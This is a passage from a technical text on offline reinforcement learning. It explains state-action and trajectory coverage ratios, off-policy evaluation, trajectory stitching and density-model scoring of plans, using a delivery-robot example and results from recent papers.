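Retraining on planned trajectories gave mixed results. Without replanning, success fell from 24% to 14% in the maze but rose from 10% to 18% on Wall. Results with CEM were also mixed. One likely reason is that each correction changes the model, and the next search optimises against the new model and can find different errors.

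For each recorded step, adversarial training finds the small change to the state and action that most increases the model's error, then trains the model to predict the recorded next state from the changed inputs. It uses no planner or simulator. The training makes the predicted cost vary more smoothly with the actions, so a gradient-based search is less likely to get stuck. But it also trains the model to treat small changes as if they made no difference, which is wrong at a door frame, where a centimetre determines whether the robot gets through.

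Retraining on planned trajectories supplies true outcomes, but only if someone executes the plans. This is impossible with only a fixed log, and with a real robot it means running plans that are likely to be wrong.

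## Coverage ratios for steps and for trajectories

Engineers who cannot execute new plans can measure the model's average error only on the log, and the error can be larger under a planner that takes rare steps more often. In the earlier example, the mispredicted tight turns add 0.05 centimetres to the average error on the log. If a planner takes such a turn every 20 steps, the turns are 50 times as frequent as in the log and add 2.5 centimetres. Coverage ratios limit how large such an increase can be.

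### Two ratios

Let $\mu$ be the policy that collected the data and $\pi$ a new policy, which may simply be a fixed plan. Both run for $H$ steps. Write $d^\pi_t(s,a)$ for the probability that $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The *state-action coverage ratio* is

$$C_{\text{sa}}=\max_{t,s,a}\frac{d^\pi_t(s,a)}{d^\mu_t(s,a)}$$

If the model's average error at some step is $\varepsilon$ on the data, it is at most $C_{\text{sa}}\,\varepsilon$ under $\pi$, because $\pi$ visits no pair more than $C_{\text{sa}}$ times as often as $\mu$ does. The *trajectory coverage ratio* compares the probabilities of whole sequences:

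$$C_{\text{traj}}=\max_\tau\frac{p^\pi(\tau)}{p^\mu(\tau)}=\max_\tau\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\mu(a_t|s_t)}$$

The product contains only action probabilities because the starting state and the dynamics are the same under both policies and cancel.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, give a short proof that the state-action ratio never exceeds the trajectory ratio. The probability of visiting a pair is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that pass through it, so

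$$\frac{d^\pi_t(s,a)}{d^\mu_t(s,a)}=\frac{\sum_{\tau\ni(s,a)}p^\pi(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau\ni(s,a)}p^\mu(\tau)}\le C_{\text{traj}}$$

Each term in the upper sum is at most $C_{\text{traj}}$ times the matching term in the lower one, so the same is true of the sums.

With finitely many states and actions, the state-action ratio is finite exactly when every state-action pair that $\pi$ visits has support at the step where it occurs, and the trajectory ratio is finite exactly when every trajectory of $\pi$ has support. The ratios also measure how thin the support is. With continuous commands, a plan that always gives one exact command has an infinite ratio, so engineers have to treat nearby commands as equal.

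The trajectory ratio can be much larger than the state-action ratio. Suppose a robot drives down a corridor with 20 pillars, passing each on the left or the right and returning to the middle before the next. On the recorded drives, it chose sides at random. The plan is to pass every pillar on the left. At each pillar, the robot goes left with probability 1 under the plan and probability 1/2 in the data, so the state-action ratio is 2. The probability of passing all 20 pillars on the left in the data is $1/2^{20}$, so the trajectory ratio is 1,048,576. For a window of ten pillars, the trajectory ratio is 1,024.

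Even a policy that barely differs from the recorded one can have a large trajectory ratio. If it goes left with probability 0.505 instead of 0.5, the state-action ratio is only 1.01. But over the 600 steps of one of the delivery robot's drives, the trajectory ratio would be $1.01^{600}$, or about 390.

### The curse of horizon

The gap between the ratios first became a practical problem in *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how well a new policy would do from trajectories that another policy recorded. The classical method, importance sampling, multiplies the total reward of each recorded trajectory by the weight

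$$w(\tau)=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\mu(a_t|s_t)}$$

and averages the results. In the pillar example, the weight is 1,048,576 for a drive that passes every pillar on the left and zero for all others. The estimate is correct on average over many logs. But a log of 10,000 drives has a 99% chance of containing no such drive, and then the estimate is zero whatever the true reward.

The variance of the weight can grow exponentially with the number of steps, a problem that Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) named in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*. Because the expected total reward depends only on occupancy, they weight each recorded reward by just the ratio $d^\pi(s,a)/d^\mu(s,a)$. In the pillar example, this ratio is 2 for every left pass and 0 for every right pass, so about half the drives count at each pillar.

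A circle of states illustrates the difference between per-step and whole-trajectory weights. The recorded policy moves clockwise with a fixed probability and otherwise anticlockwise, and the new policy swaps the two probabilities. By symmetry, both policies spend the same share of time in every state in the long run, so the per-step weight is the ratio of their action probabilities at that step. If the fixed probability is 0.7, this weight has a variance of 0.76, while the product of the ratios over 20 steps has a variance of about 83,000.

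In most problems there is no such symmetry, and the ratio of state visits, $w(s)=d^\pi(s)/d^\mu(s)$, depends on dynamics that nobody knows. Liu, Tang and colleagues estimate it from a balance condition. For long-run averages, it is

$$w(s')=\mathbb E\!\left[\,w(s)\,\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}\;\middle|\;s'\right]$$

where the average runs over recorded transitions that end in $s'$. In other words, the reweighted visits that flow into a state must add up to the reweighted visits to that state. This replaces an enormous variance with an estimation problem, and it relies on a complete state, which the product of action ratios does not need if the recorded action probabilities are known.

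Weighting by state visits does not always reduce the variance. In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2020) calculated exact variances for problems with only two steps. In one problem, the variance was 0.23 with the product weight and 0.32 with the state-visit weight, even though the state-visit ratios were exactly right. This can happen because the variance of a sum depends on how its terms vary together. The product weight may make errors at different steps offset each other, and separate weights for each step can undo this. They also prove that the variance with the product weight grows exponentially with the number of steps under mild conditions, while under further conditions the variance with state-visit weights grows only with the square of the number of steps.

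### Errors that add up over a trajectory

Sometimes engineers know a model's error only as a total. Suppose a model predicts the energy the robot uses at each step, but the log records only the total for each drive, so engineers fit the model to make its predicted totals match the recorded ones. Overestimates at some pillars might cancel underestimates at others on the recorded drives but not on a new route. The obvious guarantee for the new route multiplies the mean squared error by the trajectory ratio, which is over a million in the pillar example, so it is too loose to be useful.

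Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove a far better guarantee for long trajectories, which they call the *Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma*. Let $f(s,a)$ be the error at one step and $f(\tau)=\sum_t f(s_t,a_t)$ the total. Up to a constant and logarithmic factors,

$$\mathbb E_\pi\big[f(\tau)^2\big]\;\lesssim\;H^3\,C_{\text{sa}}\;\mathbb E_\mu\big[f(\tau)^2\big]$$

They developed it to compare two ways of training language models to reason, with a score for every step or only for the final answer. The proof has three main steps:

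1. Take a state that recorded trajectories often reach. Given that state, what happens afterwards is independent of what happened before. If the error accumulated so far varied a lot between trajectories, later errors could not reliably cancel it, and the total would vary too. A small total error therefore means that the error so far is close to a fixed value $r(s)$, and the remaining error is close to $-r(s)$.
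2. States without this property must be rare in the data, so they can be at most $C_{\text{sa}}$ times as common under $\pi$.
3. Along a trajectory that avoids such states and similarly rare transitions, the error at each step is close to $r(s_{t+1})-r(s_t)$. When these differences are added up, the intermediate values cancel and only small discrepancies remain.

The discrepancies grow in proportion to $H$, so their squares grow in proportion to $H^2$. The third factor of $H$ comes from the chance of meeting a rare state or transition at any of the $H$ steps.

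The constant in this proof is 7,425, so for the pillar plan the guarantee beats the trajectory ratio only from 29 steps on. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, found a shorter proof of a sharper bound:

$$\big(\mathbb E_\pi[f(\tau)]\big)^2\;\le\;\Big(1+\sum_t\chi^2_t\Big)\,\mathbb E_\mu\big[f(\tau)^2\big]$$

Here $1+\chi^2_t$ is the average of $d^\pi_t/d^\mu_t$ over the pairs that $\pi$ visits at step $t$, so the whole factor is at most $H\,C_{\text{sa}}$. The total error is the sum of the amount expected at the start and a surprise at each step. Under $\mu$ the surprises are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add and cannot cancel. Under $\pi$ the average surprise at step $t$ is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2_t}$ times its root-mean-square size under $\mu$.

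This bound limits the average error under $\pi$, which can be small even when individual trajectories have large errors in opposite directions. The pillar plan has only one trajectory, so the average error is that trajectory's error, and $\chi^2_t$ is 1 at every pillar.

| Pillars | State-action ratio | Factor for squared total error | Trajectory ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 6 | 32 |
| 10 | 2 | 11 | 1,024 |
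| 20 | 2 | 21 | 1,048,576 |
| 50 | 2 | 51 | about $10^{15}$ |

The lemma of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie assumes that the state is complete and includes the step number, that both policies run under the same dynamics from the same starting state, and that the total error is bounded. It also assumes that the error at each step depends only on the current state and action. Finally, a single Markov policy must have collected the data, because otherwise the past and future of a trajectory can be linked in ways that are not captured in the state.

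In the five-state example of Ghugare and colleagues, the recorded routes are 2, 3, 5 and 1, 3, 4, and they do not come from a single Markov policy. Suppose the model overestimates the energy by one unit from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4, and underestimates it by one unit from 1 to 3 and from 3 to 5. These errors cancel on both recorded routes, so the model predicts their totals correctly. A policy that always goes from 3 to 4 has a state-action ratio of only 2, but on the new route 2, 3, 4 the model is wrong by two units. Since the error in the recorded totals is zero, no finite multiple of it can bound the error on the new route. A load missing from the log can link the two halves of a drive in the same way.

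The lemma suits quantities that add up along the real trajectory, such as energy, time or reward. It doesn't cover the position errors of a rollout, which compound.

### Events that need a whole sequence

Suppose the robot in the corridor trails a power cable. Each left pass twists the cable half a turn one way, and each right pass twists it half a turn the other way. The cable snaps after 20 passes on the left. The event "left at every pillar" is a product of 20 yes-or-no facts instead of a sum. It has probability $1/1{,}048{,}576$ in the data and probability 1 under the plan. The ratio between these probabilities is far larger than 21 or even $H^3C_{\text{sa}}$, which is 16,000 here.

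Adding a counter of left passes to the state makes the snap depend on a single step, since the cable snaps when the counter is at 19 and the robot goes left again. The lemma then applies but no longer helps, because the state-action ratio at the last pillar has risen from 2 to $2^{20}$. This step always occurs under the plan but only once in 1,048,576 drives in the data. Adding a single yes-or-no entry, "only left passes so far", instead of the counter has the same effect, much like the state "no gate so far" in Jajoo's corridors.

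A state may already contain such a counter. If the robot drifted ten centimetres to the left with each left pass instead of returning to the middle, its sideways position would indicate the number of left passes, and the state-action ratio would already be $2^{20}$ without an added counter. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie point out that language models are an extreme case. The state is the entire text so far, so the state-action ratio essentially equals the trajectory ratio.

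Even for sums, the lemma does not carry the probability of an event straight over from the data. Its proof shows that

$$\Pr_\pi\big(|f(\tau)|\ge\eta\big)\;\le\;33\,H\,C_{\text{sa}}\;\Pr_\mu\Big(|f(\tau)|\ge\frac{\eta}{15H}\Big)$$

With 20 steps, the threshold on the right is 300 times smaller. To show that the new policy's total error rarely exceeds 300 joules, engineers would need to know that errors above one joule are very rare on the recorded drives.

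Many safety requirements concern every step of a plan but are easier to handle than the cable. "No collision at any step" is also a product of yes-or-no facts. But if the log records each collision at the step where it happens and the state is complete, the chance of at least one collision is at most the sum of the chances at each step. If the chance of a collision at each recorded step is 1 in 10,000, a 20-step policy with a state-action ratio of 2 has at most a $20\times2\times0.0001$, or 0.4%, chance of colliding.

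### When the log shows only the final outcome

If the log does not record which step failed, the same requirement can become very hard to learn. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies programs that must find a good policy from recorded trajectories with one score each.

Learning remains feasible when the score is a total of rewards. Ren and Xie's algorithm uses on the order of $H^4C_{\text{sa}}/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, up to logarithmic factors and assuming suitable function classes. They also prove that some problems with a state-action ratio of at most 2 require on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, so no algorithm can improve on the dependence on $H$. An earlier lower bound for logs with a reward at every step is of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. Recording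 only the total therefore multiplies the number of trajectories needed by about $H$.

The result changes completely when a trajectory scores 1 only if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. Ren and Xie construct problems with deterministic dynamics and a state-action ratio of at most 2 in which any learner that sees $n$ trajectories falls short of the best policy by an expected amount of at least

$$\tfrac14\left(1-n\,2^{1-H}\right)$$

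in the worst case. To bring this below one eighth takes more than $2^{H-2}$ trajectories, or 262,144 for 20 steps. A combination lock with 20 two-way switches shows why. Random attempts cover both positions of every switch equally well, but nearly all of them end with the lock still closed and contain almost no information about the code. If each switch clicked when it was in the right position, a handful of attempts would reveal the code.

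Ren and Xie define a coefficient $\kappa$ to separate easy scoring rules from hard ones. It is the largest ratio, over pairs of candidate sets of step rewards, of how much the step rewards differ to how much the resulting scores differ, with both differences averaged over the data. If two codes for the lock differ in one switch, their step rewards differ at that switch on every attempt, but whether the lock opens differs on only two of the 1,048,576 sequences, so $\kappa$ is at least 524,288. Another coefficient, $\chi$, measures how much information about the step rewards remains when the program computes values backwards from the end. It equals 1 for ordinary totals. Under additional conditions on the scoring rule, the number of trajectories needed is polynomial in $H$ as long as both coefficients are moderate.

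### Good coverage and merged states

Complete trajectories, a score at every step and a modest state-action ratio may not be enough if the learner represents too little of the problem. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) examines programs that estimate a policy's value without a model of the dynamics, using a set of candidate value functions, one of which is correct. It constructs problems with two actions, a state-action ratio polynomial in $H$, and complete trajectories recorded by a single policy. The number of trajectories needed still grows exponentially with $H$.

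The problem arises when states have equal values but lead to different places. In a very large state space, hardly any state occurs twice in the data, so the program has to pool experience from similar states. If every candidate function gives two states the same values, the program cannot tell them apart, and in the worst case it can do no better than merge them. The merged state then behaves like an average of the two weighted by the data, even if the new policy visits only one of them. The same averaging occurs when the log omits the robot's load, but here the log is complete and the merging happens during learning.

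A policy can therefore reach very different places in the merged problem than in the real one. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues prove that the coverage ratio in the merged problem governs how much data is needed to estimate a policy's value in the worst case. They give an example where the ordinary state-action ratio is of order $H^3$ but the merged ratio grows exponentially with $H$. They also show how to convert any hard problem with data from separate steps into a hard one with complete trajectories, so keeping the steps of each recorded trajectory together does not help in the worst case.

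The theorem does not apply directly to a planner that learns its model of the dynamics. If the set of models the planner can learn includes the true one, the amount of data needed depends on the ordinary coverage ratio and the complexity of that set. But in practice, a world model that compresses camera images may merge places that look alike but lead to different rooms. The relevant coverage ratio is then over the states the model can distinguish, and a small ratio is reassuring only if the merged places behave alike.

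## Trajectory stitching in offline reinforcement learning

A route can have a low state-action coverage ratio even if no recorded drive followed it from end to end. Programs that learn from fixed data often find such routes, which is called stitching, and researchers can test the routes in a simulator. Stitching is the main evidence that a trajectory can be correct even if nobody recorded it.

### How value crosses from one recording to another

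Suppose this time that the delivery robot is already empty when its morning drives end in the lobby, so the joined route from the loading bay to the workshop is sound. A learning program gets a reward of 1 when the robot reaches the workshop. It uses *dynamic programming*, in which the value of a step is its reward plus $\gamma$ times the highest value among the actions recorded in the next state. All values start at zero, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and an afternoon drive takes 40 steps from the lobby to the workshop.

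After one pass through the log, only the last step before the workshop has a value, which is 1. After two passes, the step before it has a value of 0.99. After 40 passes, the step that leaves the lobby has a value of $0.99^{39}$, or about 0.68. On the next pass, the last step of the morning drive gets a value of 0.67 because it leads into the lobby, even though no morning drive went near the workshop. If the morning drive is 60 steps long, the step that leaves the loading bay gets a value of 0.37 after another 59 passes.

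In each state, the program then chooses the recorded action with the highest value, which takes the robot from the bay to the workshop. Each update uses a single transition, regardless of which drive it came from. The updates would therefore pass value across the lobby in the same way if the morning robots were loaded and the log omitted the load.

### Imitating whole sequences

Another family of methods avoids dynamic programming, which can be unstable with neural networks. These methods learn to imitate the recorded actions, given the total reward or the goal that the trajectory went on to reach. To get good behaviour, the user asks for a high total. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the policy that such a method learns from unlimited data as

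$$\pi(a|s,g)=\beta(a|s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g|s,a)}{P_\beta(g|s)}$$

Here $\beta$ is the policy that collected the data and $g$ is the requested total. The method makes an action more likely if recorded trajectories containing it often ended with that total.

Their counterexample has three states and episodes of two steps. Some episodes start in state 0 and move to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. Those that reach state 2 always take the bad action there, and every episode from state 0 earns nothing. Other episodes start elsewhere, take the good action in state 2, and earn 1. The best plan is to go from state 0 to state 2 and take the good action, but no episode does both.

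Dynamic programming finds this plan because the good action gives state 2 a value of 1, which makes moving there from state 0 worth 1 too. The data don't determine what the imitating method does when the user asks for a total reward of 1 in state 0, because no recorded episode from there earned it. If the user asks for 0, the policy goes to state 2 half the time. The usual procedure subtracts the rewards received so far from the request, so the request in state 2 is still 0 and the policy takes the bad action. Asking for 0 in state 0 and 1 in state 2 would succeed half the time, but the user would have to know the solution already to choose those requests. Even this fails with a *decision transformer*, a network that imitates actions given the whole history, because no episode that came through state 0 took the good action in state 2. More data of the same kind would not fix these failures.

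A neural network might still generalise to a total it has never seen, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a simulated point moving around a wall. In an easy dataset, some trajectories led from the start to an intermediate region, and others led from that region to the goal. RvS, an imitation method that uses only the current state, did almost as well as dynamic programming, while a decision transformer failed completely. RvS also failed when they added trajectories that led from the start in another direction. It had succeeded on the easy dataset by copying the most common behaviour, which happened to lead to the right place. TD3+BC, which combines dynamic programming with imitation, also had trouble with the harder data.

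Imitating whole sequences can also require far more data than dynamic programming, which needs only examples of the individual transitions. In another of their examples, with deterministic dynamics and only four states, one first action leads to a branch where the reward can reach 1 per step, and the other leads to a branch where it can reach 0.5. Only a total reward above $H/2$ identifies the better branch, and recorded trajectories of $H$ steps reach such a total with probability at most $10^{-H/2}$. For 20 steps, that is at most one in ten billion.

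Imitating successful episodes can also go wrong when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the recorded policy takes a good gamble in 10% of episodes and a bad gamble in the other 90%. The good gamble succeeds 90% of the time and the bad one 10%. Each gamble then succeeds in 9% of all episodes, so half of the successful episodes come from the bad gamble. A method that imitates successful episodes therefore picks the bad gamble half the time.

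Sequence imitation also has advantages. Trained on only 25 human demonstrations of handling a pen, the decision transformer outperformed both dynamic-programming methods that Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried. They also prove that imitation finds the best policy if the dynamics are deterministic, the user requests the right total reward, and that total has positive probability in the data from every starting state. The last condition is a form of whole-trajectory support, and stitching is useful when it does not hold.

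### Combinatorial generalisation

Ghugare and colleagues made this failure measurable. Researchers had used "stitching" for several abilities, including finding rare short routes and improving on the recorded policy. Ghugare's group focused on connecting a start and a goal that never occur in the same trajectory, like states 2 and 4 in their five-state example.

Let $f(s,g)$ be a policy's success rate at reaching goal $g$ from state $s$. They define *combinatorial generalisation* by the difference

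$$\mathbb E_{(s,g)\sim\text{cloned policy}}\big[f(s,g)\big]-\mathbb E_{(s,g)\sim\text{data}}\big[f(s,g)\big]$$

The first average uses pairs of a state and a later state from the cloned policy's trajectories, and the second uses such pairs from the recorded trajectories. A difference near zero means the policy performs about as well on new combinations as on old ones.

The D4RL maze datasets, the usual benchmark for stitching, were a poor test by this standard. Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the test's start and goal pairs already occurred together in the data. They collected new data in the same mazes, with each recorded policy confined to its own region, and tested policies on starts and goals from different regions. RvS and the decision transformer both did badly. Increasing the data tenfold, to 10 million transitions, barely helped the decision transformer, and adding layers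 made no difference.

What did help was *temporal augmentation*, which changes the goals in the training examples:

1. Take a recorded state, the action that followed, and a goal reached later in the same trajectory.
2. Find a state close to that goal, usually in another trajectory.
3. Pick a new goal from the later part of that other trajectory.
4. Train the policy to take the original action when asked for the new goal.

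If one drive goes from the bay to the lobby and another goes from the lobby to the workshop, augmentation produces an example of starting at the bay with the workshop as the goal. Across ten environments, augmentation improved success by up to 2.5 times. It helped RvS on five of six tasks with ordinary states and on all four with images, where the distance between states was the distance between their pixel values.

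The second step depends on what "close" means. Ghugare and colleagues group states by distance, so two points on either side of a thin wall count as close. In *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) compared routes in one of the rebuilt mazes and found that augmentation often led to routes through walls. Each half of such a route may be well supported, but the step joining them is impossible because it passes through a wall.

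Their own method keeps imitation but adds an estimate of how likely each action is to lead to the goal. When choosing actions, it conditions on the highest probability that the data support. It beat augmentation in all the rebuilt point mazes. On six of the older ant mazes, it scored a total of 316.4 out of 600, compared with 174.8 for the best earlier imitation method with a full set of results and 432.0 for IQL, a dynamic-programming method. Most of the test pairs in the older mazes occur together in the data, so that comparison measures much besides stitching.

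It is also unclear why the method stitches at all. Lei and colleagues fit the probability to goals reached within the same trajectory, so a perfect fit would assign zero to any goal that no trajectory reaches from a given state. The gain on joined routes presumably comes from the network giving similar states similar probabilities.

### Stitching without dynamic programming

Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested that possibility by comparing two ways of learning values. *Temporal-difference* (TD) learning, the step-by-step form of dynamic programming, updates a value from the estimated value of the next state. *Monte Carlo* learning uses only what happened later in the same trajectory, so it does not explicitly pass value from one trajectory to another. If stitching required TD learning, Monte Carlo methods should fail at it.

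The task is to carry boxes to target positions on a grid. In the *Few-to-Many* version, some boxes already stand on their targets during training, but none do in the test. This task is closed because the targets are part of the goal, not the state, so solutions can stay among familiar states. On a 5 × 5 grid with three boxes, agents were trained to move two and tested on moving all three. Most methods performed almost as well in the test as in training, whether they used TD or Monte Carlo learning. The exception was the Monte Carlo version of DQN, a standard value-learning method, which performed poorly, probably because it explored too little. Contrastive RL, another Monte Carlo method, still did well when trained to move three boxes and tested on moving four.

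The results were very different on *Quarters*, the open task in which agents practise moves between neighbouring quarters of the board, here a 6 × 6 grid, and must then make a diagonal move. With one box, DQN with TD learning succeeded almost every time, while the Monte Carlo methods did much worse in the test than in training. DQN got worse with each added box, and its test success rate with four boxes was 0%.

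As boxes are added, training can quickly leave more arrangements unfamiliar. If the boxes never leave the two quarters involved in each training episode, training can cover every position on the board with one box, but only 74% of all arrangements with two boxes, 41% with three, and 20% with four. Bortkiewicz and colleagues watched the agents and saw more failures from unfamiliar arrangements as the number of boxes rose.

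TD learning was therefore unnecessary for stitching in the closed task and insufficient for it in the open one, even though the agents could collect 500 million transitions of their own. A check on single states could have flagged the unfamiliar arrangements, but only if it scored all the boxes together, because each box's position is familiar on its own.

Larger networks also narrowed the gap between training and test for both kinds of learning. Most of the experiments used networks with two layers of 256 units, and the larger ones had eight layers of 1,024. Bortkiewicz and colleagues conclude that size mattered more than the choice between TD and Monte Carlo. Ghugare and colleagues found that more layers did not help, but their decision transformer imitated a fixed dataset, whereas these agents learned values and gathered their own data. The larger networks were tested only on Few-to-Many,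 so there is no evidence that size helps once a solution leaves the familiar states.

### Building joined trajectories as training data

Some methods make the joins explicit by building new trajectories from old ones and adding them to the training data. Each join must pass a test of whether the system could really make that step.

Hepburn and Montana (2022), in *Model-based Trajectory Stitching for Improved Offline Reinforcement Learning*, allow only joins of a single step between recorded states. For a recorded move from $s$ to $s'$, their program looks for another recorded state $\hat s'$ that satisfies

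$$p(\hat s'|s)\ge p(s'|s)\qquad\text{and}\qquad V(\hat s')>V(s')$$

The new state must have a higher estimated value than the recorded one and be at least as likely to follow $s$, according to a learned model. To be cautious, the program uses the lowest of several models' likelihood estimates for the new state. Another network then supplies an action that could lead from $s$ to the new state. A joined trajectory replaces the original only if its total reward is more than 10% higher.

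The likelihood condition is a per-step support check with a threshold that adapts to the data. It works less well when outcomes depend on chance. For example, the door opens for the robot nine times out of ten. An open door is more likely than a closed one and has a higher value, so the program can replace a recorded failure with a success. The door would then appear to always open in the new data.

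The benchmark tasks, simulated walking and running, have no such doors. Training an imitating policy on the joined data raised its average score from 77.1 to 96.8 on data that mix mediocre and expert behaviour, and from 34.3 to 50.5 on data from a policy still in training. On pure expert data there was almost no room for improvement. The joins themselves seem to matter. Giving more weight to high-value states in the original data raised one score only from 62.3 to 66.0, while joining raised it to 94.8. Hepburn and Montana measured how well the resulting policies performed but did not replay the joins in the simulator to check whether they were possible.

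Later methods bridge longer gaps and check the joins. Lee and Choi (2025), in *State-Covering Trajectory Stitching for Diffusion Planners*, first train a network to place states so that the distance between them approximates the number of steps from one to the other. Two points on either side of a wall should then be far apart. The program finds recorded segments that start near the end of a trajectory and chooses one that leads in a consistent direction and into new territory. A diffusion model, which generates sequences by gradually removing noise, regenerates the stretch up to the end of that segment to smooth the join. Another network infers the actions.

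The joins were tested by executing the inferred action in the simulator and measuring the squared distance between the true next state and the next state in the joined trajectory. Redrawing substantially reduced this error. The program does not use this error to reject bad joins, and cannot do so without a simulator.

In a giant maze with a simulated ant, each recorded trajectory covered at most four cells, so a solution could require up to eight trajectories. A planner trained on the original data never succeeded, but the same planner trained on joined data succeeded 87% of the time. Over eight maze datasets, its average rose from 25.4% to 96.8%. Other learning methods gained less from the same joined data, and one fell from 31% to 26% in a large point maze.

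Lee and Choi acknowledge that their learned distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot represent actions that are hard to undo. For the delivery robot, going up a staircase would count as the same distance as going down, so a joined trajectory might include climbing the stairs.

### Impossible transitions in useful data

*ASTRO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar learned distance to choose where to join trajectories, but also to filter the proposed sequences. It picks pairs of states from a sequence, compares the number of steps between them with the learned distance, and discards the sequence if the two differ by too much on average. A network then proposes actions to connect the states, and a learned dynamics model predicts where those actions lead. The network revises the actions based on how far the predicted states are from the intended ones.

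They measured how often the resulting transitions were physically impossible. For each transition, they put the simulator in the first state and tried random actions. If none led close enough to the second state, they counted a violation. The table compares the full method with two simpler ones in a large ant maze. The last column gives the success rate of a policy trained on the data.

| Method of building the joined data | Impossible transitions | Success |
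|---|---|---|
| None, original data only | – | 29.2% |
| Plan the states, then infer the actions | 17.4% | 35.9% |
| Plan the actions, without feedback | 12.3% | 46.5% |
| Full method | 5.3% | 57.3% |

A violation rate of 5.3% is low for a single transition, but a 20-step bridge would contain at least one violation in 66% of cases if violations were independent. They may well cluster at the joins, which would make the 66% too high. The 5.3% could also be too high or too low. Random actions can miss the one action that works, which inflates the count. The count can also be too low, because a transition passes if any action produces it, even if the action stored in the data does not.

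In the second row of the table, about one transition in six was impossible, yet training on these data gave a better policy than training on the original data alone. A rise in success therefore does not show that the joined trajectories in the training data were feasible. Some of the benefit probably comes from showing the policy roughly which way the goal lies, since the policy can correct its course once it is moving. In another maze, with a simulated humanoid, the same simple method lowered success from 17.5% to 11.5%.

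Even the full method left some tasks almost unsolved. In the giant ant maze, the policies trained by Yu and colleagues scored 0% with one learning algorithm and 10.4% with another. Lee and Choi's system scored 87% in that maze, but it used a planner and a separate controller, so the results are not directly comparable.

### From benchmark success to a single plan

Using a joined route requires knowing whether that particular route works, but a benchmark gives an average over many attempts by a system that keeps measuring its real state. In Lee and Choi's experiments, the plan is a series of waypoints, and the controller chooses each action from the ant's actual position. The system can also replan every 200 steps. Without replanning, success fell from 87% to 84% in the giant ant maze and from 100% to 89% in the giant point maze. These are good results for a system that can correct itself,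 but they do not identify the plans that fail, and a fixed sequence of actions would have no controller to correct errors.

The benchmarks also make P1 easy to satisfy. The simulated ant's state includes its position and the condition of its joints, and it leaves out nothing like a parcel. Success on these benchmarks shows that a new sequence is harmless when the state is complete, the joins are possible and the combined states are familiar. A planner using a real robot's log has to establish that all three conditions hold for its plan. It should score the joining transition, including the action and outcome, because a wall can separate two familiar places. It should also score the whole state at once, because familiar boxes can form an unfamiliar arrangement.

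In the parcel plan, whether the routes can be joined depends on a transition in the lobby. Once the log records the robot's load, dynamic programming no longer carries value from the workshop back to the loaded morning drives. If the log also records someone unloading the robot in the lobby, it contains a real transition from the loaded state to the empty one. Value can then propagate back to the morning drives, and the joined route correctly includes a stop to unload the parcel.

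## Density models over whole trajectories and over segments

Even if the joining transition and the full state at every step are familiar, the order of the steps may be new. The most direct way to test a plan as a whole is to fit a density model to the recorded trajectories and compute the plan's probability. Counting how often the plan appears in the recordings won't work, because almost every long trajectory is new. The model has to compute a sequence's probability from the probabilities of smaller parts, and the choice of parts determines which new sequences get a high probability.

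### Two ways to score a sequence

An *autoregressive* model multiplies the probabilities of the elements in order, each given all the earlier ones. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

$$\log p(x_1,\ldots,x_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\,|\,x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

An element may be a state, an action or a code that represents several steps. Because each factor depends on all earlier elements, such a model can learn that drives from the loading bay never continue down the ramp.

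To train a *diffusion model*, engineers add random noise to recorded trajectories, and a network learns to estimate that noise. To generate a trajectory, the network starts from pure noise and removes it gradually from all the trajectory's steps at once. The network does not output a probability, but its squared error in estimating the noise, summed over all noise levels with suitable weights, gives an upper bound on $-\log p$, so a plan that it denoises accurately has a high density under the model.

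Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Planning in a Compact Latent Action Space*, use an autoregressive score in their Trajectory Autoencoding Planner. One network compresses every three steps into one of 512 codes. Another estimates the probability of each code, given the current state $s_1$ and the codes before it. A plan of 15 steps is then a sequence of $M=5$ codes, and the planner maximises

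$$\hat R+\alpha\,\ln\min\!\big(p(z_1,\ldots,z_M|s_1),\;\beta^M\big)$$

where $\hat R$ is the predicted total reward. While the plan's probability is above $\beta^M$, the second term is constant and only the reward matters. Below that threshold, every drop in probability by a factor of 2.7 costs $\alpha$, which is more than the largest possible reward. Jiang and colleagues tried six thresholds on twelve datasets of simulated walking and running.

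| Threshold $\beta$ | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 57.6 |
| 0.002 | 80.5 |
| 0.01 | 81.0 |
| 0.05 | 82.5 |
| 0.1 | 82.8 |
| 0.5 | 65.8 |

With the lowest threshold, the penalty hardly ever applies, and the planner picks some unlikely plans whose high predicted reward comes from prediction errors. With the highest threshold, almost no plan reaches it, so the planner picks the most likely plan regardless of its reward. For thresholds between 0.002 and 0.1, a fiftyfold range, the average barely changes.

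The threshold applies to the product of the codes' probabilities, not to each one. For $\beta=0.05$ and five codes, the threshold is about 1 in 3.2 million. If four of the codes have a probability of one half each, the fifth can be as rare as 1 in 200,000 and the plan still passes. A whole-trajectory score can therefore miss a single unprecedented move that a per-step check would catch.

The score also leaves out everything before the current state. If the log omits the load, a loaded delivery robot replanning in the lobby gets the same score for the ramp as an empty one. Another limitation, which Jiang and colleagues name, is that the model does not separate chance in the operators' choices from chance in the environment. A plan that relies on the door being open, which happens nine times out of ten, would be rated highly probable even though the robot can't choose to have it open.

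### Likeliest and typical sequences

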